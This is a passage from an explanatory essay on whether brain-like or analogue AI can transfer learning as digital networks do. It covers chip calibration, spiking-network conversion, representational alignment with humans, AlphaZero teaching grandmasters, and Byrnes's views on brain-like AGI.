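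$$Wx = R_{\text{out}}^{\top}\big(R_{\text{out}}WR_{\text{in}}^{\top}\big)\big(R_{\text{in}}(x-\mu)\big)+W\mu$$

The two sides are equal because each rotation cancels out and the last term adds back what was subtracted. The chip stores only the first bracket, and a digital processor does the rest. The rotations spread unusually large weights over many devices. Otherwise, one very large weight would confine all the others to a small part of the chip's range, where even small errors would be large relative to them.

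Li, Ferro and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters*, used training instead, also in simulation. They left the analogue weights alone and trained small digital adapters, 0.52% as large as the model, to compensate for the errors. The table compares the results on tasks where the researchers reported accuracy before, during and after the damage:

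| Model and test | Digital | Analogue, uncorrected | Analogue, corrected | Share of the loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, labelling images | 84.5% | 37.4% | 82.9% | 97% |
| Phi-4, average of language tests | 74.4% | 27.0% | 72.2% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, choosing a passage's ending | 78.9% | 29.5% | 67.7% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, working out what a pronoun refers to | 73.9% | 51.8% | 55.8% | 18% |

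The first two rows come from Karfakis and Gupta's calibration and the last two from the adapters. Guessing would score 25% and 50% on the two tests, and the uncorrected Llama model scored close to that. Differences between devices cause some of the damage, but Karfakis and Gupta's chips also lost accuracy because they converted each result to a digital number with only 6 bits.

Li and colleagues exposed their adapters to new random errors at every training step, so the adapters learned to tolerate analogue errors in general rather than the errors of one particular chip. If this works on real chips, the same adapter should work on all of them.

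Measurements on real chips are less alarming, though the networks are much smaller. *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (2025) reports tests of five copies of one analogue chip. The chips' error differed from the software network's by 0.84% to 2.18%, and on 90.3% of the test samples, every chip gave the same answer as the software network in every run. *RACE-AIMC* (2026) points out that different chips make different mistakes, so a system with several of them has to work out which one to rely on.

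Better devices would also help. In *Adapting magnetoresistive memory devices for accurate and on-chip-training-free in-memory computing*, Xiao, Naik and colleagues (2024) tested over a million mass-produced magnetic devices and found that each behaved very consistently from one use to the next. They matched software accuracy without training on the chip by adjusting the network in software to suit such devices.

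### Learning on the chip itself

Hinton's argument is mainly about machines that learn on their own hardware. These machines need a learning method that works without an accurate model of the device. Backpropagation is poorly suited to analogue hardware because it needs extra circuits, whose imperfections corrupt the error signals. Ulmann and colleagues describe an alternative called equilibrium propagation. The circuit settles once with its outputs free and once with them pushed weakly towards the right answer. Each weight then changes according to how the voltage across its own device differs between the two states. Because the learning happens on the real hardware, the calculation already includes the hardware's imperfections.

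Such learning now works on physical devices. *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability* (2026) reports training on up to 8,064 memristors, devices whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. The method is a variant of Hinton's forward-forward algorithm, which trains each layer without sending errors backwards. Accuracy stayed stable for a month.

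Other engineers include the chip itself in ordinary training. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes this as the most accurate way to expose a model to all of one chip's imperfections, but the resulting model is tailored to that chip. *Hardware-conscious Software Training for Deep Neural Network Inference Accelerator Chips* (2026) proposes a compromise in which engineers measure each chip's electrical offsets and train a separate version of the network for it in software. The study used simulated offsets. A company that used either method would have to repeat some training for every chip it sold.

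### Converting ordinary networks into spiking ones

Analogue devices resemble the brain in their physics, while spiking networks have units that work much like neurons, building up charge and sending a spike when it passes a threshold. Engineers usually train an ordinary network with backpropagation and then convert it to a spiking one, in which each unit's spike rate represents the number the original unit would output.

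The precision of a spike rate depends on how many time steps the network runs for. Suppose a unit in the ordinary network outputs 0.37. In 4 time steps, the spiking unit's closest match is one spike, or 0.25. In 16 steps it can spike 6 times, which gives 0.375. More steps make the output more accurate but slower, and *NeuroTrain* (2026), a survey, notes that the delay reduces the energy savings that make spiking attractive. One remedy is to train the ordinary network with outputs already rounded to the levels that the spiking version can express.

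Conversion has improved a great deal. The figures below come from *Efficient ANN-SNN Conversion with Error Compensation Learning* (2025) for the ResNet models, *Reducing ANN-SNN Conversion Error via Residual Membrane Potential Alignment* (2026) for VGG16 and ViT-B/16, and *One-Timestep is Enough* (2025) for EVA. All are tests of labelling images:

| Converted network | Test | Time steps | Accuracy |
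|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 94.75% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 95.99% |
| ResNet-34 | ImageNet | 16 | 72.37% |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 16 | 56.46% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 6 | 78.12% |
| EVA | ImageNet | 1 | 88.8% |

With 4 steps, the converted ResNet-18 does about as well as the ordinary network it came from. Conversion can still go badly on harder images, as it does for VGG16 even with 16 steps.

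The conversions that lose the least accuracy also loosen the definition of "spiking", which makes the resulting networks less brain-like. A unit that either spikes or doesn't can express only two values in a single time step. *One-Timestep is Enough* instead uses units that can send spikes of several sizes, which makes them less like biological neurons. Transformers are also hard to convert, because parts of attention have no natural spiking equivalent. *A New Perspective on ANN-to-SNN Conversion* (2026) leaves the attention queries as ordinary numbers by default to preserve accuracy.

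A neural network can keep what it has learned when it is converted into a spiking network, a more brain-like design. The converted weights are still numbers, so anyone can copy them to another digital machine that runs the same spiking network.

One older experiment combined both kinds of resemblance to the brain. *Characterization of Off-wafer Pulse Communication in BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (2026) describes how researchers trained an ordinary network to recognise handwritten digits, converted it to a spiking one and loaded it onto BrainScaleS, an analogue system the size of a whole silicon wafer. They then tuned the weights specifically for that wafer, using spikes recorded from the hardware. The tuned network was 95% accurate, compared with 97% for the software network.

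### Reading the settings back out

The obvious reply to Hinton is that people can measure an analogue chip, as engineers already do when they load weights. The review *Hardware implementation of memristor-based artificial neural networks* describes the usual procedure, write-verify, in which engineers set a device, read it back and correct it.

The same method can recover what a chip has learned. If an engineer applies a voltage to a single input line of an array, the output currents reveal every weight on that line. An array with 512 input lines and 512 output lines holds 262,144 weights, which the engineer could read with 512 such measurements. The engineer could then load the values into a second chip, measure its outputs and correct the differences.

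In *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks*, Filippeschi, Brazzini and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring devices in a 16-by-16 silicon array interfere with each other's readings. Two adjacent lines active together deliver less current than the sum of what they deliver separately, so measuring one line at a time gives the wrong values for normal use. Modelling the interference doubled the precision of the readings. Retraining three small networks with the same model recovered the accuracy of their software versions.

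Training a copy of a chip to imitate the original could make up for whatever was missed in measuring the original's settings. In *Hinton*, a LessWrong post about Hinton's claim, the gears to ascension (2023) suggested that copying the measured settings before this training would work better than imitation alone. The copy would not be exact, but it wouldn't need to be for most purposes.

The main objection is the work required to transfer learning between analogue chips. *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (2018) points out that precise calibration requires exhaustively mapping each chip's response, and that quicker methods leave errors that can affect the transfer of networks between chips. This work may be modest for a single copy. An owner could read out a valuable model once, store it digitally and then only have to calibrate each new chip.

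Pooling what many analogue chips have learned is harder than copying one chip. If a thousand chips were learning different things at once, each round of pooling would require reading and translating the changes from every chip, combining them, and loading the result back. Digital copies can combine their changes by averaging numbers. Hinton's claim that digital machines have an advantage is therefore stronger for continual sharing than for making copies.

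This reply works because today's analogue chips have a separate line to each row of devices and because engineers designed them to imitate a software network. A brain has no such lines. A machine that had grown its own connections, or that used effects nobody had thought to measure, might not have them either, and then imitation could be the only way to transfer what it had learned.

### The medium or the design

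Xi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-platform frequency-domain physical neural networks with identical models and parameters*, come close to separating the physical medium from the design. They ran one small network, with identical weights and no retraining, on three kinds of analogue hardware, which computed with light, radio-frequency electronics and sound waves. The network told T-shirts, trousers, trainers and bags apart with 97.6%, 98.4% and 98.2% accuracy respectively, compared with 98.4% for a digital calculation.

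The transfer worked because the devices stored nothing that the network had learned. The researchers gave each pixel and each weight its own frequency in a single input signal, with a strength that stood for its value. Each device only multiplied the signal by itself. This makes components at frequencies $f$ and $g$ produce a new component at $f+g$, with a strength proportional to the product of theirs. The products the network needs therefore appear at known frequencies, whether the signal is light or sound. The task was easy and the network had only about 12,000 weights, so the result doesn't show that a large model could move as freely, but it does show that using analogue hardware doesn't by itself prevent exact copying.

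A brain-like design doesn't prevent learning from transferring to other systems, since a digital machine can run a spiking network and copy its weights. Copying fails when the learned settings depend on unmeasured peculiarities of one device. This can happen in analogue chips of any design. Robust training reduces the problem by making the settings depend less on those peculiarities.

Two analogue chips made to the same plan provide the closest comparison for the two hypotheses. They are equally brain-like, yet Xu and colleagues' simulated network lost about a third of its accuracy when it was moved between such devices. The matching hypothesis can explain that loss if "matching" covers small physical differences as well as design, but the brain hypothesis can't. An AGI of any design would face this problem on hardware like Hinton's, while even a brain-like AGI would avoid it on digital chips.

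## Whether resemblance to the brain helps people and machines teach each other

When people and machines teach each other, one party has a human brain, so the brain hypothesis and the matching hypothesis both predict that more brain-like machines will learn better from people and teach them better. Experiments with people and machines can still show whether the resemblance helps at all, and whether a machine can resemble a brain without being built like one.

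Most of this work concerns internal representations. A machine's representations resemble a person's if both treat the same things as similar, for example by placing a wolf closer to a dog than to a sofa. Researchers call this representational alignment, which is different from sharing human values.

### What makes a network's representations brain-like

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained eight versions of DINOv3, a vision model from Meta that learns from images without labels. The versions differed in size, amount of training and kind of training images. The researchers compared them with brain scans of eight people who had each looked at 10,000 photographs, and with magnetic recordings from four people, which show the timing of brain activity more precisely.

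As in the audiobook study, a regression predicted brain activity from the model's internal states. If each row of $X$ holds the state for one image, and the same row of $Y$ holds the brain activity, the regression looks for the table of numbers $W$ that minimises

$$\lVert Y-XW\rVert^{2}+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^{2}$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second keeps the numbers in $W$ small so that the formula doesn't fit noise. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity on held-back images, and a perfect score is 1.

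Larger models scored only slightly higher. The average correlation was 0.096 for a model with 21 million weights and 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion. Training mattered more, roughly tripling the average score of the largest version, which has 7 billion weights. That score reached half its final value after about 2% of the training. These averages cover many parts of the brain, and the correlation was 0.45 in the best-predicted spot.

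To test the effect of the images, the researchers trained three models of the same size on 10 million images each. One trained on everyday photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. All three became more brain-like with training, but the one trained on everyday photographs scored highest. The researchers suggest this is because human brains develop while seeing scenes like those in the photographs.

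The models first came to match the brain areas that handle simple visual features, and matched the prefrontal cortex, which supports more abstract thought, only after far more training. The areas they matched last tend to be the ones that grow most between infancy and adulthood.

All eight versions were transformers, so the study can't show whether a more brain-like architecture would have helped. Other comparisons suggest it would make little difference. Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2021), in *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models*, compared 72 networks with scans of 16 regions of the human visual system. Even stark differences in architecture had very little effect on how well a network predicted the scans, but the task it was trained on had a clear effect. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, reached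 a similar result with nine architectures and a brain region that responds to objects.

*System identification of neural systems* (2023) compared neural networks with recordings from macaque monkeys. In three of four visual areas, the scores of very different architectures had a standard deviation below 0.03. The exception was V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. The three best models of V1 came from a family designed to include V1's known properties. So copying the brain's design can make a network more brain-like, at least where scientists know enough about that design.

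Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, offer an explanation for why architecture matters so little. They broke the internal states of many networks into more than 200,000 dimensions and scored each one separately on how well the other networks' states could predict it and how well brain scans could.

Most dimensions appeared in only one network and not in the brain. Those the brain did share were mostly ones that all the networks had learned. Among 19 networks with different architectures, the rank correlation between how widely networks shared a dimension and how well it matched the brain was 0.65. It fell to 0.40 after a correction for the dimensions along which a network varies most, which tend to score well on both measures. Very few dimensions were shared with the brain but limited to certain kinds of network. When Chen and Bonner reduced each network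 to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions, its similarity to the brain changed little.

In vision, then, much of what a network shares with the brain it also shares with other networks. This gives people and machines some common ground that nobody had to design. How much is less clear, because the scores are quite lenient. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) points out that two models with similar scores may capture different aspects of the brain's responses, since each prediction draws on many model units. In V1, a random network's score got closer to a trained one's only when the regression could combine hundreds of the random network's units.

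### Whether human-like models learn more from people

One way to test whether alignment helps is few-shot learning, in which a model learns something new from a few labelled examples. People supply the labels, so a model that needs fewer of them is learning more from each.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, measured how closely 491 vision models matched people's judgements of which pictures are similar, using more than 425,000 judgements from 1,200 people. They then trained a small classifier on each model's internal states, using between 1 and 80 examples of each of 100 kinds of object. The most human-like models learned best, followed by the least human-like, and those in the middle did worst.

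They had predicted this shape from a theory. Suppose that Alice can see a new object and Bob can't. Alice helps Bob place it among objects they both know by answering questions such as "Is it more like a cat than a car?" Bob interprets each answer using his own sense of what is similar. If Alice and Bob disagree on a share $\varepsilon$ of such comparisons, then her answers reach him as if over a faulty line that turns a yes into a no, or a no into a yes, with probability $\varepsilon$. Information theory gives the useful content of each answer in bits:

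$$C(\varepsilon)=1+\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

The number of answers Bob needs grows in proportion to $1/C$:

| Share of comparisons on which they disagree | Useful content of each answer | Answers needed, compared with full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 1.9 times as many |
| 30% | 0.12 bits | 8.4 times as many |
| 50% | 0 bits | No number is enough |
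| 90% | 0.53 bits | 1.9 times as many |

The last row matches the second because if Bob disagrees with Alice nine times out of ten, he can reverse all her answers and be right nine times out of ten.

The theory explains the right-hand side of the U, where models agree closely with people, better than the left. A model whose similarity judgments are unrelated to ours would still agree with us on about half of these comparisons by chance, which the theory predicts is the worst level of agreement. To benefit from low alignment, a model would have to disagree with people systematically, which seems unlikely for a network trained on ordinary photographs. The models on the left may learn well for other reasons. For example, all the models in the BEiT family had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, perhaps because of their design or training.

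The same pattern appeared when the researchers tested the models on unusual images. The table gives the average accuracy of the five models with the highest alignment, the five closest to the average and the five with the lowest:

| Test images | Most aligned | Average | Least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most models | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other versions of familiar objects | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
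| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

These groups are small, and the averages don't account for the models' general accuracy. But across all 491 models, alignment still predicted performance on unusual images after a correction for general accuracy.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that high alignment with people is often sufficient, but not necessary, for learning well from few examples. The claim that it isn't necessary is safer, because one family of models that learns well without resembling people is enough to support it. The claim that it is often sufficient rests on a correlation. The researchers note that larger models, models trained on a bigger image collection and models trained by distillation tended to score higher on alignment, few-shot learning or both. Alignment might be a side effect of good training rather than a cause of good learning. Alignment accounted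 for about 20% of the variation in learning from a single example, and less when the new images were handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs used to measure alignment.

Their paper opens with the example of a 16th-century alchemist watching a modern chemist carry out a reaction. The alchemist would probably learn little, because the two understand materials so differently. Both have the same kind of brain, so a shared design doesn't guarantee that one person can learn easily from another.

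### Making models more human-like on purpose

A stronger test is to make a model more human-like and see whether it improves. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, did this with several leading vision models. They started from a public collection of 4.7 million answers from people who saw pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. The collection had too few pictures to retrain large models, so the researchers adjusted one model until its choices resembled people's, had it judge 10 million new sets of three images, and trained the other models to reproduce its judgements.

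The original models were good at fine distinctions, such as between dog breeds, but poor at broad ones. One represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits because of their similar texture, colour or background. On odd-one-out questions about broadly different kinds of things, the models agreed with the majority of people 36–57% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. After the training, they agreed 66–69% of the time, more often than people agreed with each other (62%). This is possible because the majority view is more consistent than any one person's.

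The researchers then tested whether the change had made the models better at other tasks, giving each model one labelled example per category from ten image collections, including birds, flowers and places. Accuracy improved in 32 of the 40 combinations of model and collection. The largest gain they highlight was for DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, whose accuracy on pictures of pets became 2.7 times as high. All the models also did better on photographs that tend to fool AI systems, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

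This is much better evidence that alignment helps than a comparison of ready-made models, because each model was compared with itself. It also fits the U-shape, where a loss is expected only for models that move from low to middling alignment, and this training took most of them to a high level. But eight of the 40 combinations did not improve. The researchers also warn that human judgement has flaws and contradictions, so a perfect match with people may not be desirable.

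The models became more human-like by learning indirectly from human judgements, with no change to their architecture. Before this training, models that had learned in different ways organised images quite differently from one another, and afterwards they organised them much more similarly. People's sense of similarity had served as a kind of common standard. Hanson expected common standards to make it easier for AIs to share content, and this one might do so, although the researchers tested the models on images and did not try to pass skills between them.

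Models that resemble brain activity don't always match human judgements, and the reverse is also true. Raugel and colleagues found that training a model on everyday photographs made its states more like brain activity. Yet Muttenthaler and colleagues report that models trained on Ecoset, a collection of natural images meant to reflect human experience, had severe difficulty matching people's judgements of similarity. Of the two kinds of resemblance, matching human judgements is the one that has been shown to help with learning.

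### Accurate teachers and aligned teachers

Alignment might matter just as much when the machine is the teacher. *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) introduces a task that varies a teacher's accuracy and its alignment with the student separately. Each object on a grid belongs to a category. The teacher, a computer program, has a label for every object but may reveal only one per category, and the student must infer the rest. To create misalignment, the researchers shuffled some objects on the teacher's grid, so that objects close together for the teacher were far apart for the student. To make a teacher less accurate, they gave it some wrong labels.

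A smaller version shows how a worse-informed teacher can do better. Suppose six dinosaurs stand in a row, numbered 1 to 6 from the teacher's point of view. Dinosaurs 1 to 3 belong to category A and the others to category B. The student gives each unlabelled dinosaur the label of the nearest labelled one.

| Teacher | Labels revealed | Order in which the student sees the dinosaurs | Correct guesses out of 4 |
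|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and aligned | 2 is A, 5 is B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 |
| Accurate but misaligned | 2 is A, 5 is B | 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 | 2 |
| Aligned, but has dinosaur 4 in category A | 3 is A, 6 is B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3 |

The accurate but misaligned teacher picked the examples it saw as most typical of each category, but they were not typical to the student. The teacher with a wrong label chose slightly worse examples, but they still made sense to the student.

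In simulations with many grids, Sucholutsky and colleagues found the same trade-off. They then recruited 480 people as students, each taught by a teacher at one of six levels of alignment. Some saw a blank grid and others a grid of cartoon dinosaurs. People generally did better with better-aligned teachers. A teacher with no errors and an alignment of 0.3 produced about the same results as one with a 40% error rate and an alignment of 0.8.

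That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because none of these people had a teacher that made mistakes. Collecting data for every combination would have cost too much, so the researchers changed some of the correct answers at random afterwards and re-marked people's guesses. A person actually taught by an error-prone teacher might have noticed contradictions or stopped trusting it. The benefit of alignment also depended on the task. When each category filled one column of the blank grid, the correlation between alignment and accuracy was 0.59, which could easily have been chance with so few levels. Many people don't seem to expect categories to come in columns, and some filled in the grid with patterns of their own.

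Considering alignment as well as teacher accuracy added little when the researchers assigned simulated students to simulated teachers. In one set of tests, students averaged 33% accuracy when assigned at random, 37% when all were sent to the most accurate teacher, 38% when assigned by both accuracy and alignment, and 43% under the best possible assignment. In another set, assigning by accuracy alone and by both measures tied at 39%, though the top tenth of students scored 61% when alignment was included and 57% when it wasn't.

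A teacher can also adapt to the student. The researchers tested a program that ignores its own arrangement of the objects, tries up to 100 sets of examples on a simulated copy of the student, and uses the set that works best. With one student, this works as well as perfect alignment. The advantage drops quickly as the class grows, because no single set of examples suits everyone.

A machine with an accurate model of how its student thinks can teach without thinking that way itself. The program in the experiment was given the right model of its student, whereas a real teacher would have to work it out. A brain-like machine might find this easier because it could use itself as a first guess. But that would only save it some effort, since a machine of any design could learn about people from enough examples of how they respond.

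### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

These tasks all concern things people already understand. A harder case is a machine that has learned something no person knows. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes an attempt to teach people what AlphaZero had discovered about chess. Like AlphaGo Zero, the program learned only by playing against itself, so nothing in its training pushed it to organise its knowledge in a way people would find natural.

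The researchers first looked for signs that AlphaZero had learned things people had not, and a mathematical analysis showed that its games contain features absent from human games. They then developed a method for finding concepts in AlphaZero's internal representations without deciding in advance what to look for. They kept only concepts that were new compared with human play and that could be taught to another AI agent. The second requirement uses transfer between machines to select concepts for people, because a concept that no other program can learn is unlikely to help a person.

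There were no words for these concepts, so the researchers illustrated each one with chess puzzles instead of trying to explain it. Four of the world's top grandmasters studied the puzzles along with AlphaZero's solutions, and all four then did better than at the start.

The study tested only four people, and comparing their scores with their earlier ones can't fully separate learning a concept from getting used to the puzzles. The method also selects for concepts that are easy to teach, so it reveals little about how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could not learn. Doing better on puzzles also falls far short of playing like AlphaZero. Even so, the study is good evidence that a machine that did not learn from people can teach them something new.

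The teaching worked because AlphaZero and the grandmasters, despite their different designs, shared the same chess positions, legal moves and definition of winning. The grandmasters could also use decades of experience to work out why a surprising move was good. A beginner looking at the same puzzles would probably have learned much less, despite having the same kind of brain as the grandmasters. Many fields have no equivalent of the shared board, so a machine might need to find another way to present what it has learned.

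### What language models learn from people

Language models are by far the largest example of learning that passes from people to machines. People wrote most of the models' training text, so pretraining is rather like distillation from millions of senders, none of whom had to cooperate. Yet the models resemble the brain very little in learning rule, layout or hardware. What people put into writing can evidently pass into a machine of a very different design.

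Their internal states resemble brain activity to some extent, but at least part of that resemblance results from the transfer. DINOv3's states also became more like brain activity as it trained, most of all when it trained on the kind of scene that people see. A machine that acquires some human-like representations by learning from human data can't have needed all of them beforehand.

A more brain-like design might still reduce the amount of data required. Pythia-1B, a small model by current standards, was trained on 300 billion tokens. A person speaking four tokens a second would have to talk nonstop for about 2,400 years to say that much, and children learn to speak from a tiny fraction of it. The comparison is not entirely fair, because children also see, touch and ask questions, and because Pythia-1B's training text covered far more subjects than any child learns about. But it suggests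 that people learn more from each sentence, and nobody knows how much of that ability depends on the brain's design.

### Whether a brain-like AGI could learn the same way

Some people expect a brain-like AGI to be worse than a language model at absorbing what people know, at least at first. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that language models will never become superintelligent, but a different kind of AI will. He describes the human cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random and can learn anything from farming to rocket design. Nobody knows how the algorithm works, but he expects someone to find out, and he calls AI that uses it brain-like AGI.

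Byrnes thinks language models get almost all their power from imitating human text. Imitation gives them impressive abilities quickly, but he sees existing human knowledge as a natural ceiling. Brain-like AGI would learn from people only in the loose sense that people learn from each other. If Alice says something Byrnes doesn't understand, he notices and says "huh?" He doesn't usually start repeating her words in similar situations, and doing so would give him no ability that language models lack.

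He adds that children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they created a new sign language. A language model never trained on grammatical text would not start producing any. Byrnes takes this as evidence that imitation is the wrong way to think about how brains learn.

Byrnes prefers to compare a brain-like AGI to AlphaZero. Such an AGI would start from nothing and work its way up to human understanding. He thinks that reaching human level would be most of the work, and that a system able to get there could go further with very little additional research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. Going from a seemingly irrelevant system to a superintelligence could then take two years at most. If he is right, a brain-like AGI could not learn from people in the way that machines have learned most from them, and it would overtake people soon after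 catching up.

Much of this depends on whether brains really make so little use of imitation. People pick up accents, phrases and manners from those around them without deciding to, and a lot of that looks like learning to predict what others will do. They may do it less well than language models because they hear far less language and remember less of it. Imitation also teaches language models to do more than repeat things, since a model trained on a lot of public code gets better at programming tasks that none of that code addressed.

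The Nicaraguan children developed a grammar without copying one, but this doesn't show that people gain little from copying, since children who hear a language learn it instead of inventing their own. The same problem arose with AlphaGo Zero in the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky.

Starting with imitation need not limit a system to what people already know. Today's leading systems first learn to imitate human text, then train further by trial and error, the kind of learning that took AlphaZero past human players. Byrnes believes that such further training will never make language models superintelligent, but he does not argue for this in the post.

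Engineers could also add to the brain's design. Even if the cortex doesn't directly use imitation, they could look for a way to pretrain a brain-like AGI on text, or connect it to a language model that it could question at any time. Byrnes might reply that knowledge gained this way would be shallow, but a system that could learn anything should be able to learn from a good reference book.

He seems to accept a version of this. He expects that a brain-like AGI that knew nothing about cryptocurrency could surpass any human expert after a day of reading, which at its speed would amount to months or years of study. So his machines could still learn what people have written down by reading and practising, as a student does. But they would lack a language model's ability to absorb a whole library during training without having to understand it first.

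If so, the experiments on teaching would matter more for brain-like AGIs than for language models. A learner that notices when it is confused can ask for a better example. The students in Sucholutsky and colleagues' grid experiments could not, because they received one set of labels and had no chance to reply. If the learner could ask, a person could correct a misalignment as it appeared, without needing to know in advance how the machine represented the problem.

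Byrnes also lists ways brain-like AGIs could outdo people, and several are forms of transfer. The AGIs could be cloned, merge the weight changes of their clones, and communicate at high bandwidth. Ordinary digital networks can already be cloned and merged this way, so neither ability depends on a brain-like design.
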